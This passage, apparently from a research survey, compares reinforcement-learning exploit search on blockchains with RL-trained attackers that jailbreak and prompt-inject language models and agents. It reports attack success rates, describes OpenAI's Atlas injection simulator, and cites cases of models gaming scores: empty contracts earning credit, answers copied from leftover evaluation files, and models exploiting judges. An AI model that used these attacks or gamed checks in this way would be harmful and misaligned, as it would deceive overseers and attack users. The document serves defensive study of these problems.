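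Guo and colleagues trained DialTree against only a Llama model with one billion parameters. They then tested it on 200 new goals against 12 other models, all from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-4o as a separate judge. It succeeded 81.5% of the time on average, ranging from 53.5% against gpt-oss-20b to 90% against GPT-4.1 mini. The best of eight other methods averaged about 37%.

DialTree also sent the fewest messages per goal in the tests, while two methods that repeatedly revise a prompt sent around 40. But this count leaves out the messages DialTree sent during training, so it does not show that RL beats simpler search when both send the same total number of messages. Comparing DialTree with the same attacker before RL, when it had only been fine-tuned on 397 example conversations, is better evidence of what the training did. RL improved its results against all 12 targets.

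### Training the attacker and defender together

An experiment with a fixed target cannot show what happens when a developer repairs the faults an attacker finds. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, published by Microsoft researchers in June 2026, trained the attacker and the defender in alternation with GRPO.

The attacker earned one score for how fully and harmfully the target's answer met the goal, and another for whether its message was coherent and kept to the goal and the assigned strategy. Attackers that reasoned before writing earned a third score for concise, committed reasoning. On harmful requests, the defender's reward was one minus the attacker's first score. On harmless requests, the defender earned reward for being helpful, because otherwise it could earn a perfect score by refusing everything.

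Before joint training, the researchers trained attackers alone against GPT-4.1. They also tested the untrained models with the same instructions, so the results are some of the clearest evidence of what RL adds. A 14-billion-parameter attacker that could send up to five messages succeeded on 60% of the goals in the HarmBench benchmark before training and 91% afterwards. A 7-billion-parameter attacker went from 37% to 84.5%. Models stripped of their safeguards but not trained as attackers reached at most 55%, so removing safeguards was not enough to match the trained attackers.

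Joint training made the defender much more resistant to attacks. After training with the larger attacker, its rate of harmful answers fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak, a harder set of requests. With the smaller attacker, the WildJailbreak rate fell only to 31.7%. Both attackers had already been trained before joint training began. When both sides started untrained, the defender soon dominated because weak attacks were easy to refuse.

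This resistance came with more refusals of harmless requests. The defender trained with the larger attacker answered 88.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 99.2%. Its scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed.

The attacker also became repetitive. Two remedies that preserve randomness in the choice of individual words did little to help, because an attacker can vary its words without changing its approach. The defender improved least on a set of jailbreaks unlike those in its training, where its failure rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that the narrow range of attacks may explain this.

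### Where the narrowing begins

An attacker's attempts can become less varied during training even when the defender is also learning and old attacks stop working. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three joint training runs that used the same 14-billion-parameter attacker model and a different defender each time. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. After 24 updates to the attacker, attacks on the same goal were 37% to 39% closer in meaning than at the start, and the success rate on the first attempt had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Some of the loss of variety came from the attacks getting longer, because long texts tend to have similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was about 30%.

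*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compares an attacker trained against a frozen defender with one trained against a defender that was also learning. After 12 updates, the first attacker retained 50% of its original variety and the second retained 89%. After 24 updates, they retained 52% and 55%. A learning defender therefore seemed to delay the loss of variety without preventing it. Even the delay is uncertain, because each setup was run only once and the two runs already differed before the defender's first update.

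The records from these runs suggest that the narrowing begins with the reward. From the first round, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. Attempts similar to an earlier success were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work, so each round of training favoured the same kinds of attack again. By the end of both runs, at least 80% of the attacks opened with the same four words. This fits the theory, in which an attacker concentrates on a few attacks even when the target is fixed and the judge is accurate.

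Rewarding novelty is an incomplete remedy. *PIPETTE* (2026) finds that attackers can earn diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, and proposes rewarding strategies not yet in a running record. *CoFiBreak* (2026) adds two complementary diversity rewards to a conversational attacker.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead changes the objective so that the attacker learns to write each text with a probability proportional to its reward. A slightly better attack then becomes only slightly more common. In the theory section's example with five types of attack, the best type would make up about 22% of attempts, compared with 97% under a weak drift penalty. Zhao and colleagues object that an earlier method of this kind needed a starting collection of known attacks and had no incentive to search for new types.

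### Goals judged by meaning and goals checked by an action

Guo and colleagues call rewards that depend on a judge's reading of an answer "non-verifiable", unlike rewards in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. Rewards for attacking an agent can be more like those in mathematics and coding. If the attacker's goal is to make the agent call a particular tool with particular details, a program can look for that call in the log. This check gives the same result every time, much like comparing account balances on a forked chain.

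Some prompt injections are hard to check with a program. Beutel and colleagues' goals included making the target answer in a certain style, which a program could not easily recognise. They used a language model to judge this goal and also the goal of making the target add a link, which a program could have found.

Checking an action also removes partial credit. If the agent calls the right tool but gets one detail wrong, the attack fails, and the attacker gets no more reward than if the agent had ignored it. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, about 98% of GRPO groups with 16 attempts will contain no success and provide no training signal. In *Learning to Inject* (ICML 2026), Chen, Zhang and Tramer supplemented this rare yes-or-no signal with comparisons between each candidate and the best one so far.

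Judging answers by meaning makes partial credit easier to give, because a judge can rate one failed answer as closer to the goal than another. This helps the attacker learn but also gives it more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes. DeFi researchers face a similar choice between profit, which is a reliable signal but rare, and code coverage, which changes more often but does not measure theft.

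### Trained attackers and people

Nasr and colleagues (October 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On a selected subset, human attackers succeeded in every case and automated search succeeded in 69%.

The automated search in those last two figures used a method other than RL, so they do not compare people with RL. The human result combines the efforts of more than 500 participants, so it shows what a large group can find, not how well one expert would do. The figures do show that an automated search can miss attacks.

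### What had to be added to the mining loop

SquirRL used the same basic loop of action, observation, reward and update, and some of the same algorithms, though the other parts of the setup have much less in common. It used PPO for several competing miners, and both the curiosity-driven attacker and DiveR-CT used PPO to train models that write text.

| Part | SquirRL's mining experiments | Attackers trained against language models |
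|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A new network | A language model, sometimes fine-tuned on example attacks |
| Possible actions | A few legal moves | Any text, with limits or penalties to keep it usable |
| Goal | The same in every game | Often hundreds or thousands of different goals |
| Measure of success | Count of accepted blocks | A judge, or a program that checks an action |
| Repeating a success | No disadvantage | Often reduced with a novelty reward |
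| Others that may learn | Rival miners | The target |

Starting from a language model replaces some of the help people gave SquirRL. Hou and colleagues had to start some games from positions reached by a known attack, while a language model can already write a plausible message. But RL can damage that ability. Early in DialTree's training, the share of invalid outputs rose from almost none to more than 70%, and Guo and colleagues had to change the update rule to protect the required format. SquirRL's miner could not produce invalid outputs because it could choose only from a list of moves.

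The novelty reward partly resembles SquirRL's temporary bonus for waiting. Hou and colleagues could remove that bonus before training ended because they wanted only one profitable strategy. A red team wants varied attacks, so it usually has to keep its novelty reward. RLF, the contract fuzzer, is closer to red-teaming in this respect because it kept its reward for code coverage.

RL also made a larger measured difference in these experiments than in contract fuzzing. RLF found about 10% more flaws than a similar fuzzer trained by imitation, while RL raised the success rate of Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter attacker by about half and more than doubled the smaller attacker's. However, the two comparisons measure different things, since RLF's score counts flaws across many contracts, whereas an attacker's success rate can rise when it uses one effective approach for every goal.

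## Checks on the reward: when a scored success is not a real one

The success rates in the previous section count every attempt that a judge or classifier accepted. In DeFi, a program can calculate the profit from account balances, which leaves much less room for error. The difference matters most when real successes are rare, because even a fairly accurate judge can then accept more false successes than real ones.

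### Rare successes and false wins

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts against a well-defended model, and 0.5% of them truly succeed. The judge labels every real success correctly but also labels 2% of the failures as successes.

| | Attempts | Scored as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Failures | 9,950 | 199 |
| Total | 10,000 | 249 |

The reported success rate is 2.49%, about five times the true rate, because only 50 of the 249 reported wins, or about 20%, are real. The judge still scores about 98% of all attempts correctly. Against a weak target that failed half the time, 98% of the reported wins would be real. With the same judge, the share of reported wins that are real therefore falls as the target improves.

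Counting by goal makes this worse if a single win counts as achieving a goal. If each goal gets 100 attempts and scoring mistakes are independent, a target that never failed would still appear to fail on 87% of the goals.

False wins also affect training. With GRPO and 16 attempts per goal, about 33% of groups would contain at least one scored win, but only about 8% would contain a real one. In most of the groups the attacker learns from, every scored win would therefore be false.

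*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this problem in real red-teaming data. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four open models under five kinds of attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate made up to 10,000 attempts per request and used a judge to pick the most harmful result. The researchers corrected each attack's rate by multiplying it by the share of its flagged responses that people also considered harmful. After this correction, the same attack had the lowest rate.

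The paper also tested four other judges on a balanced selection of the labelled responses and found them only slightly better than chance. It concludes that judges are about as reliable as a coin flip in this kind of testing. That conclusion is too broad because the sample left out every response the original judge had called safe, including the plain refusals that judges usually get right. The result is weak evidence about a judge's accuracy over all attempts, but it is a good reason to distrust reported successes that nobody has checked.

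### When the attacker learns to cause the mistakes

A false win may be a random mistake by the judge, so it does not show that the attacker has learned to fool the judge. Random mistakes would push the attacker in different directions during training and mostly cancel out. Reward hacking begins when the mistakes depend on something the attacker can repeat. Training then makes that feature more common, and the judge's error rate rises even though the judge has not changed.

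To check whether scored successes are real, researchers can measure the judge's error rate before and after training. Wang (2026) did this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* with school mathematics problems, which have known answers. Small language models wrote solutions, and a fixed judge that could see the problem but not the answer decided which solutions to reward. In one pairing, the judge accepted 26.5% of wrong solutions before training and 86% late in training. Meanwhile, the share of new problems the model solved fell from 33% to 25%.

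The original 26.5% came from judge error, and the rise to 86% came from learned exploitation. A larger judge from the same family was exploited less, and its rate rose from 16% to 47%. Some of the wrong solutions it accepted were ordinary. In one, every step was correct except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

Wang also trained the models with the correct answers as the reward. The share of problems solved by a 1.5-billion-parameter model then rose by about 5 percentage points, but the 0.5-billion-parameter model in the pairing above showed no clear gain. The judge may therefore not be the only reason the smaller model failed to improve.

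An attacker might exploit a judge more slowly than Wang's models did, because those models wrote the text that the judge read. In red-teaming, the target writes the response, so the attacker mostly influences the judge indirectly. There is still some evidence that attackers exploit judges. Beutel and colleagues' attackers raised a moderation score while ignoring their assigned goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports reward hacking in early experiments with one goal and one detector, but no significant cases in later experiments with many goals, each with its own scoring instructions. The later experiments changed both the goals and the scoring, so either could be the reason.

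*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares two versions of one attack method more directly. On responses from a Llama model, one judge ranked a harmful response above a harmless one 64% of the time for the ordinary version. For the version that used a judge's scores to guide its search, it did so 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Learned exploitation would produce a drop like this, but the result covers only one judge and one target. Reward hacking would also normally produce a steady rise in judge scores as attacks progressed, and the paper found none.

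An agent can also earn a false success even when the judge makes no mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found files left over from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answer for their current task from them. The answers were correct, so even a perfect judge would have accepted them. The fault was in the test environment, as it was when WeRLman's simulator revealed the next large fee to the attacker.

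### Three tests of a red-teaming reward

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, by Chengming Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, is the most detailed study of false rewards for a trained attacker. Their attacker searches for weaknesses in a financial-services system's guardrails, the filters that check what goes into and comes out of a language model. In early tests, manual checks showed that the reward overstated how many attacks had worked. Apparent wins can come from a guardrail that is offline, from one that lets everything through when it breaks down, or from errors in the judge's scoring.

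Liu and colleagues ask three things of a reward:

- **Is it informative?** The reward should distinguish stronger attacks from weaker ones. The judge therefore gives a score between 0 and 1 for how well the target complied with its policy, and the attacker's reward is one minus that score. Only a compliance score below 0.25 counts as a break.
- **Is it valid?** The reward should reflect a real failure of the guardrail. An empty response or an unreadable verdict counts as full compliance, and the software then removes that attempt from training.
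- **Is it tied to the intended goal?** The attack should have achieved the goal that earned the credit. In the paper's made-up example, the goal is to get a chocolate-cake recipe, and the target gives out someone's email address and phone number instead. That is a serious failure, but it is not the one the attacker was supposed to find.

One of the bank's tasks shows how easily an attacker could get around the validity test. The attacker has to write a text containing a particular piece of personal information, such as a phone number, and wins if a detector misses it. The easiest way to win is to leave the number out or change a digit. The detector would then correctly find nothing, so the reward gives no credit unless the exact value is present.

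Even checking whether a text contains the value is error-prone, because a text can present the same number in different ways. Liu and colleagues compared several checkers on 800 cases from the attacker. A text-recognition program combined with a matching rule missed the value in 19% of the texts that contained it and reported it in 5% of those that didn't. The best checker was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability of an answer instead of writing text. Its corresponding error rates were 3% and 2.5%.

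To study the third test, Liu and colleagues selected 274 wins for which the explanation from their usual judge, Claude Opus 4.8, suggested that it might have credited the wrong thing. One of the researchers then read the goal, the success criterion and the response in each case, and found that none of the 274 had achieved its goal.

Jev rejected 223 of these false wins, or 81%. It did not simply reject almost everything, since in the wider set of recorded attacks it rejected only about a third of the wins that Opus had credited. Nobody checked how many of the other rejected wins were real, so how often Jev rejects a real win is unknown.

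The researchers also trained a small open model, Laya, on Opus's verdicts. Laya agreed with Opus 92% of the time, compared with 80% for Jev, but it may also have learned Opus's mistakes, so higher agreement doesn't make it the better judge. The paper does not report how Laya did on the 274 false wins.

These results show that a strong judge can credit attacks that failed, but not how often it does so. The 274 cases were suspicious from the start, and they may be the easiest to spot because the judge's explanations gave them away. They come from one company, and one person reviewed them. Liu and colleagues did not train an attacker with Jev as its judge, and such an attacker might have learned to exploit Jev's mistakes instead. They also caution that a judge can make an error that the attacker did not learn to cause.

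### Shortcuts in CyberChainBench

A program that checks real outcomes can have faults too. Huang and colleagues found several in their own scoring for CyberChainBench, which they released in June 2026. They built the benchmark from 541 real attacks on nine blockchains between 2020 and 2026, which earned the attackers about $1.1 billion. For each task, an agent gets 30 minutes and a copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time.

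| Task | What the agent knows | What earns credit | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The contract's address and the block | Naming both the faulty function and the type of flaw | 37.5% |
| Exploit | Also the faulty function and type of flaw | Profit as a share of the original attacker's, up to 100% | 43.7% |
| Patch | Also the transactions used in the attack | Blocking the attack while past legitimate transactions still work | 23.4% |

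GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, got all three scores. (The older GPT-5.2's patching score is 24.5% in one results table but 17.5% in another.) The exploit task used 200 of the incidents. The patch task used 94, because the owners of most contracts cannot replace the code, and the test also needs published source code and suitable past transactions.

The detection score depends on an answer key drafted by an AI model. People reviewed all 541 cases and corrected 141 inconsistencies. The scoring program also gave agents no credit for correct answers worded differently from the key, such as "unsafe external call" for a flaw listed as "reentrancy". Huang and colleagues fixed this with a list of equivalent terms.

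The exploit score had the opposite problem. An early version gave 0.3 points out of 1 to any contract that compiled, presumably to reward progress before an agent made any money. Agents collected these points by submitting empty contracts, which compile but do nothing. An agent could have averaged 30% this way without ever attempting an attack. Under the final rules, which reward only profit, five of the ten combinations of model and software scored below 30%.

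In the patch task, agents found that they could stop an attack by making the faulty function reject every call, which also locked out the contract's legitimate users. Huang and colleagues also required that past legitimate transactions still succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of the attacks but kept the contract working in only 1.1% of cases. If the score had measured only blocked attacks, Gemini would have been far ahead of every other model.

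Huang and colleagues tested these agents without training them on the score. The agents found the shortcuts just by checking their drafts repeatedly and keeping the best result. An attacker trained with RL would have many more chances to find them, and each success would make it more likely to use the same trick again.

The compilation bonus failed because compiling is much easier than stealing money, and an agent can do it without getting any closer to a theft. SquirRL's bonus for waiting carried a similar risk, but that bonus was temporary. CyberChainBench still gives partial credit, such as 0.5 for an exploit that earns half of the original profit, but this is harder to game because the agent has to take some money to get any credit.

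Profit on a forked chain is a very valid reward by Liu and colleagues' tests, but it is often uninformative because it is so sparse. It is also not always tied to the intended goal, since an agent can profit from a different flaw than the one under test. This matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a particular function is safe.

### Replacing or repairing the judge

The simplest remedy is for people to check the scored successes. In the example with 10,000 attempts, they would have to read only 249 responses to find the 50 real successes. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason, and warned that automated judges are open to reward hacking. Manual checking can make a reported success rate trustworthy, but people are usually too slow to score every attempt during training. By the time they read the scored successes, the attacker may have spent most of its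 training learning to produce false ones.

AI red-teaming also depends on people agreeing about what counts as a real success, whereas a program can check a blockchain exploit by comparing balances. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, hired reviewers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. This is a sensible test of refusal, but it doesn't measure how much harm the response could do. In a check of 90 labelling assignments, the researchers agreed with the reviewers 95% of the time about whether responses were harmful.

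If people label only a sample, a formula can correct the overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where θ is the estimated true success rate, p is the share of attempts that the judge scores as wins, q₁ is the share of real successes it catches, and q₀ is the share of failures it correctly rejects. In the example, this gives (0.0249 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 1 − 1) = 0.0049 / 0.98 = 0.005, the true rate of 0.5%.

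The formula does not identify which 50 of the 249 wins are real, so it cannot give a developer a list of faults to fix or improve the attacker's reward. When successes are rare, the estimate is also very sensitive to the judge's error rate. If someone had measured the rate of false wins as 1.5% instead of 2%, the estimated success rate would have doubled to 1%, and at 2.5% it would have fallen to zero. Sampling error alone could easily cause a mistake of that size if people had labelled only 200 failures to measure the rate.

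The correction also works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and Wang's results show how far they can move during training. A correction measured on the untrained attacker's attempts could be badly wrong for the trained attacker's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of corrections for several models without a good reason. When two models are almost tied, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

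A second judge is faster than a person and can score every attempt. If it made independent mistakes at the same 2% rate, it would reduce the 199 false wins in the example to about 4. Jev's results suggest a smaller improvement. If it rejected 81% of the false wins, as it did in the bank's test, and also a third of the real ones, about 37 false wins and 33 real ones would remain. Nearly half of the remaining wins would then be real, compared with 20% before.

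However, judges often make the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev as a reward for training models to answer safely. In a public set of 267 harmful responses, Jev confidently passed 30 as safe. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, also missed 15 of those 30, compared with about 3 expected if their errors were independent. In a later check, people identified 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and no language-model judge the researchers tried caught more than one of them.

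These errors were missed harms. A red team's false wins are false alarms, where a judge flags a harmless response as harmful, and Jev raised no confident false alarms in that set. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges made the same mistakes on responses that a judge had flagged. They sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and averaging their scores did not solve the problem.

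Lee, Moon and colleagues also used Jev's probability as the reward during training. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed, according to a separate judge, fell in all 11 runs. When they turned the probability into a yes or no, that harm increased in both runs. So partial credit doesn't always encourage reward hacking, and the effect depends on what the credit measures.

A separate judge is still useful for testing an attacker after training. Guo and colleagues' judge agreed substantially with three human experts on 132 responses. But a small check like this can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

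Fixed rules remove the judge's opinion from the scoring. For example, when the goal is to make a system reveal its hidden instructions, Liu and colleagues' program looks for passages in the response that match real instructions. The rule gives the same result every time and is very hard to satisfy by accident. But it would probably miss a paraphrased leak, and most harmful advice has no fixed text to match.

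The closest equivalent to a balance check is a goal that a program can verify from the target's actions. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) takes its main measure of success from the state of the test environment, so no judge can affect that part of the reward. This approach has most of the advantages of profit as a reward, but it works only for agents that can act and for goals with a visible result. A team that tests only such goals will learn little about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. If the team adds partial credit to help the attacker learn, it also has to make sure that the attacker can't earn that credit more easily without getting the target to act.

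Running an attack can also fail to remove some false alarms. *V2E* (2026) generates an exploit for each reported flaw in a smart contract and checks whether the exploit causes a real financial loss. This removed 71 of 140 false alarms and left 69.

### Harm without profit

A balance check can also miss serious harm. Immunefi's *Vulnerability Severity Classification System*, which ranks flaws for programmes that pay people to report them, has a category for griefing, which means harming a service or its users without a profit motive. It rates temporarily freezing funds as more serious than griefing. HackenProof's *Smart contracts*, a similar guide, puts permanent freezing in the same top category as direct theft.

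According to RareSkills' *Smart Contract Security*, a bug in the Akutars NFT contract trapped about $34 million worth of ether. An agent rewarded for profit would have had no reason to report that bug, since nobody could make money from it. Xiao and colleagues report their SCONE-bench results in dollars, a measure that also misses bugs of this kind.

Red teams that rely on checkable actions can have this problem too. A program that checks only for one unauthorised email will record a failed attack if the agent deletes the user's files instead. A judge reading the whole record might notice the deletion, but it might then credit the attacker with the wrong goal, as Opus did in the bank's tests.

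Researchers can measure more than profit on a copied or private blockchain. BunnyFinder also measured what honest validators lost, which is how it found the "pyrrhic victory" attack. CyberChainBench checks whether legitimate users can still use a patched contract. Both measure harm to other people without a judge, but only because someone anticipated that harm and wrote a check for it.

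## What the attacker can see and copy

An accurate reward only measures how well an attacker's last attempt worked. To choose a better one, the attacker also needs to know the target's rules, its current state and the effect of each attempt. It helps to be able to reset everything and try again. Blockchains seem to offer all of this to anyone, and closed AI systems to almost nobody. This difference is a reason to doubt that exploit search transfers, though a weaker one once rival miners and AI developers are included.

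| | Smart contract | Rival miners | Closed AI system, for an outsider | Closed AI system, for its developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Public code | Public protocol, private strategies | Hidden weights and instructions | Available, but hard to interpret |
| Present state | Public | Public chain, but not withheld blocks | Only what the system displays | Everything the system has read and written |
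| Effect of an attempt | Exact | Visible once miners publish their blocks | The reply and some actions | The reply, all actions and the reasoning |
| Reset and retry | Exact copy | Simulation with assumed rivals | New conversation, within usage limits | Copy, with random variation |

### Copying a contract

SCONE-bench shows how much an attacker on a public chain can know. Besides the source code, Xiao and colleagues gave the agent the target's token balances, its stored variables and details of the exchanges that trade its token. The agent ran its scripts on a copy of the chain, which it could discard after a run to start again from the same state.

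The most obvious exception is missing source code. When Xiao and colleagues filtered new tokens on Binance Smart Chain, only about 60% of those that had traded recently (23,500 of 39,000) had verified source code. Developers publish source code voluntarily. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) explains that the blockchain itself stores bytecode, the compiled form that computers run, which is public but hard for people to inspect.

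Heavily used contracts are more likely to have published source code. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) looked at the 50,000 Ethereum contracts with the most transactions since 2021 and found that 7,328 of them, or 15%, had no published source. About 4% of those also seemed to have deliberately confusing bytecode, because an analysis tool could not reach at least a tenth of it. These roughly 300 contracts held more than $37 million.

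An attacker can copy a contract just as easily when its source code is unpublished, though the contract is harder to read. The bytecode runs on a forked chain just as it does on the real one, so the attacker can still try inputs and see exactly what they do. The missing source code would be a serious handicap for a language model that looks for mistakes by reading code, and a smaller one for a program that searches by trial and error.

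### What the copy leaves out

A forked chain contains everything that happened up to a certain block, but not what people are about to do. In the past, Ethereum users normally sent their transactions to a public waiting pool, the mempool, where anyone could read them before they entered a block. Many users now send them privately to the businesses that assemble blocks.

Estimates of how many transactions are sent privately conflict. *No Place to Hide* (2026) reports that the public share of token swaps on Ethereum fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% by mid-2026, although its mempool records are poor for some periods. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) counted all kinds of transactions and found that the private share rose from about 32% in November 2024 to 50% in February 2025. But *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) found just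 over 98% of completed transactions in the public mempool, in a sample of more than 35 million.

Part of the gap may come from timing. Mancino and Rezzoli count a transaction as public only if someone saw it before it entered a block, and including later sightings would raise the count. Their stricter definition is the relevant one here, because an attacker cannot plan around a transaction it learns about only after it is in a block.

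Hidden transactions mostly affect how much an attacker earns, not whether a contract has a flaw. They matter most for attacks that last several blocks, because other traders have time to respond.

For selfish miners, other people's behaviour matters much more. A miner can't see the blocks its rivals are withholding, even though they are part of the present state, so a game between several competing miners is partially observed. Even a lone attacker can only estimate how many honest miners will build on its block in a tie. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran real Ethereum software in BunnyFinder, which gave them an exact copy of the rules, but they still had to decide how the other validators would behave. An attacker can therefore copy a blockchain's program exactly but can reproduce very little of its participants' behaviour.

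### Levels of access to an AI system

Researchers describe access to AI systems as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they define these terms differently. Nasr and colleagues use three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, can watch its internal calculations and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to any number in those calculations would affect the output. At the second level, the attacker can only send inputs and receive the output text along with the probability of each possible output word. At the third, the attacker can send inputs but receives only the text.

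In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also consider the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

| What the tester can see | Nasr and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | Black-box | Black-box |
| The model's raw reasoning | No separate level | Black-box |
| Probabilities of output words | Black-box, with scores | Grey-box |
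| Full internal calculations and gradients | White-box | White-box |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" in yet another sense, to describe the access of a business that runs another company's model. The business has the system's instructions, activity logs and records of tool use, but not the weights. The typical white-box investigator is the model's owner, and the typical black-box investigator is a regulator or an outside response team.

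These labels therefore give little indication of whether a tester can see the target's reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, two evaluators could both have black-box access even if only one could read why the model refused a request.

Usually only the developer can copy a closed system in full, because a working copy needs the weights, the hidden instructions, the safety filters and the tools. If one company makes the model and another builds an agent around it, each may hold only part of the system. Anyone can copy a model with published weights, but a company that uses it may still keep its instructions and filters secret.

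### Why the same input can get different answers

Even with a copy of an AI system, an attacker may get different results from the same attack. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early in an answer can change everything after it. With an agent, web pages and search results may also change between attempts.

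An attack that works 10% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so an attacker could easily discard it as useless. Measuring its success rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 140 attempts, whereas one attempt on a forked chain would show whether an exploit worked.

Seeing output probabilities can make up for some of this, because the attacker can measure progress even when successes are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds if the model begins its answer with a particular word, and revising the attack raises that word's probability from 0.1% to 1%. An attacker who sees the probabilities can detect the tenfold improvement with one query to each version. An attacker who sees only text and tries each version 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no successes from the first and a 37% chance of seeing none from the second.

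This works less well for an agent that takes many steps, because it could reach the same harmful action in too many ways for anyone to add up their probabilities. Even its developer has to run it repeatedly and count how often the action occurs. The developer can remove most of the randomness by making the agent choose the most likely word every time, but then the test covers only one of the many things the deployed agent might do.

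Outsiders have more trouble repeating a test. Charnock and colleagues note that usage limits on public systems may prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically meaningful result. Replication also requires continued access to the same version of the model after the company has replaced it. If evaluators get access before release, the model may change before the public sees it. They also often have little time. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues write about tests for dangerous capabilities, but the same limits would make it harder to train or check an attacker.

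### OpenAI's Atlas attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI described the clearest case of a developer using its better view of its own system. It used RL to train a language model to find prompt injections that would work against the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which the agent can read pages, click and type for the user.

The attacker can test injections in a simulator before it submits a final attack. While still reasoning, it sends a possible injection to the simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and may repeat the test several times.

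The attacker uses the record to improve its current attempt, while the reward shapes its policy over training. OpenAI says the record gives the attacker richer feedback than a single pass or fail. For example, an attack fails both when the agent recognises the injected text as suspicious and when it never opens the page, but the record could show which happened.

OpenAI says its own attacker has an "asymmetric advantage" over external ones because outside users never see this reasoning. OpenAI also gives two reasons for using RL beyond the late and sparse rewards mentioned earlier. The attacker improves whenever its underlying language model does, and RL can use more computing power to search more, much as a human attacker keeps trying and learning from the results.

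According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red-teaming had found simpler failures, such as getting an agent to produce a certain phrase or misuse a tool once. OpenAI's attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company also used records of the attacks to find weaknesses outside the model, such as in its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent.

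This account shows that the method is practical, but not how much the attacker's privileged view contributed. OpenAI published no success rates and did not compare the attacker with one without access to the reasoning or the simulator. A spokesperson declined to say whether the new safeguards had measurably reduced successful injections, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*. The strategies people had missed might have come from the reasoning records, from RL, or from making far more attempts than people could.

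OpenAI plans to make full use of its white-box access to its models in the longer term, but the process it describes needs only the agent's reasoning and actions. Charnock and colleagues would call that black-box access. A company could therefore give outside testers much of this advantage without sharing the weights.

This advantage depends on how much a model's visible reasoning reveals, which later findings address. If the reasoning leaves out the real cause of a decision, an attacker learns little more from reading it than from seeing the decision itself.

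### Experiments that change the access

The rushing adversary in SquirRL's simulator showed that a better view does not always make an attacker stronger, so the value of a better view has to be measured. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of OpenAI's claim. After each failed attack, the target explained why it had failed, and a separate model used the explanation to write the next attack. Kang and colleagues compared explanations the target wrote with the full record in view to ones it wrote with only its earlier reasoning removed. A program judged success by checking the state of the test environment.

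| Target | Type of attack | Success without the reasoning | Success with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Indirect prompt injection | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Harmful request from the user | 25% | 42% |
| GPT-5.1 | Indirect prompt injection | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | Harmful request from the user | 65% | 71% |

The reasoning helped in all four cases, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The paper gives no uncertainty estimates or task counts for these figures, so the size of each gain is less certain than its direction. Unlike in OpenAI's setup, the attacker saw only an explanation based on the reasoning, and it was a prompted model not trained with RL to use such feedback.

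In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used an RL-trained attacker that saw the target's visible actions, the text around the injection and its own earlier attempts, but never the target's private reasoning. After training the attacker, they froze it and removed parts of this information. The target was the untrained version of a nine-billion-parameter model, and the attacker could make up to three injections in each of 1,187 cases.

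| Information available to the attacker | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it had during training | 460 | 38.8% |
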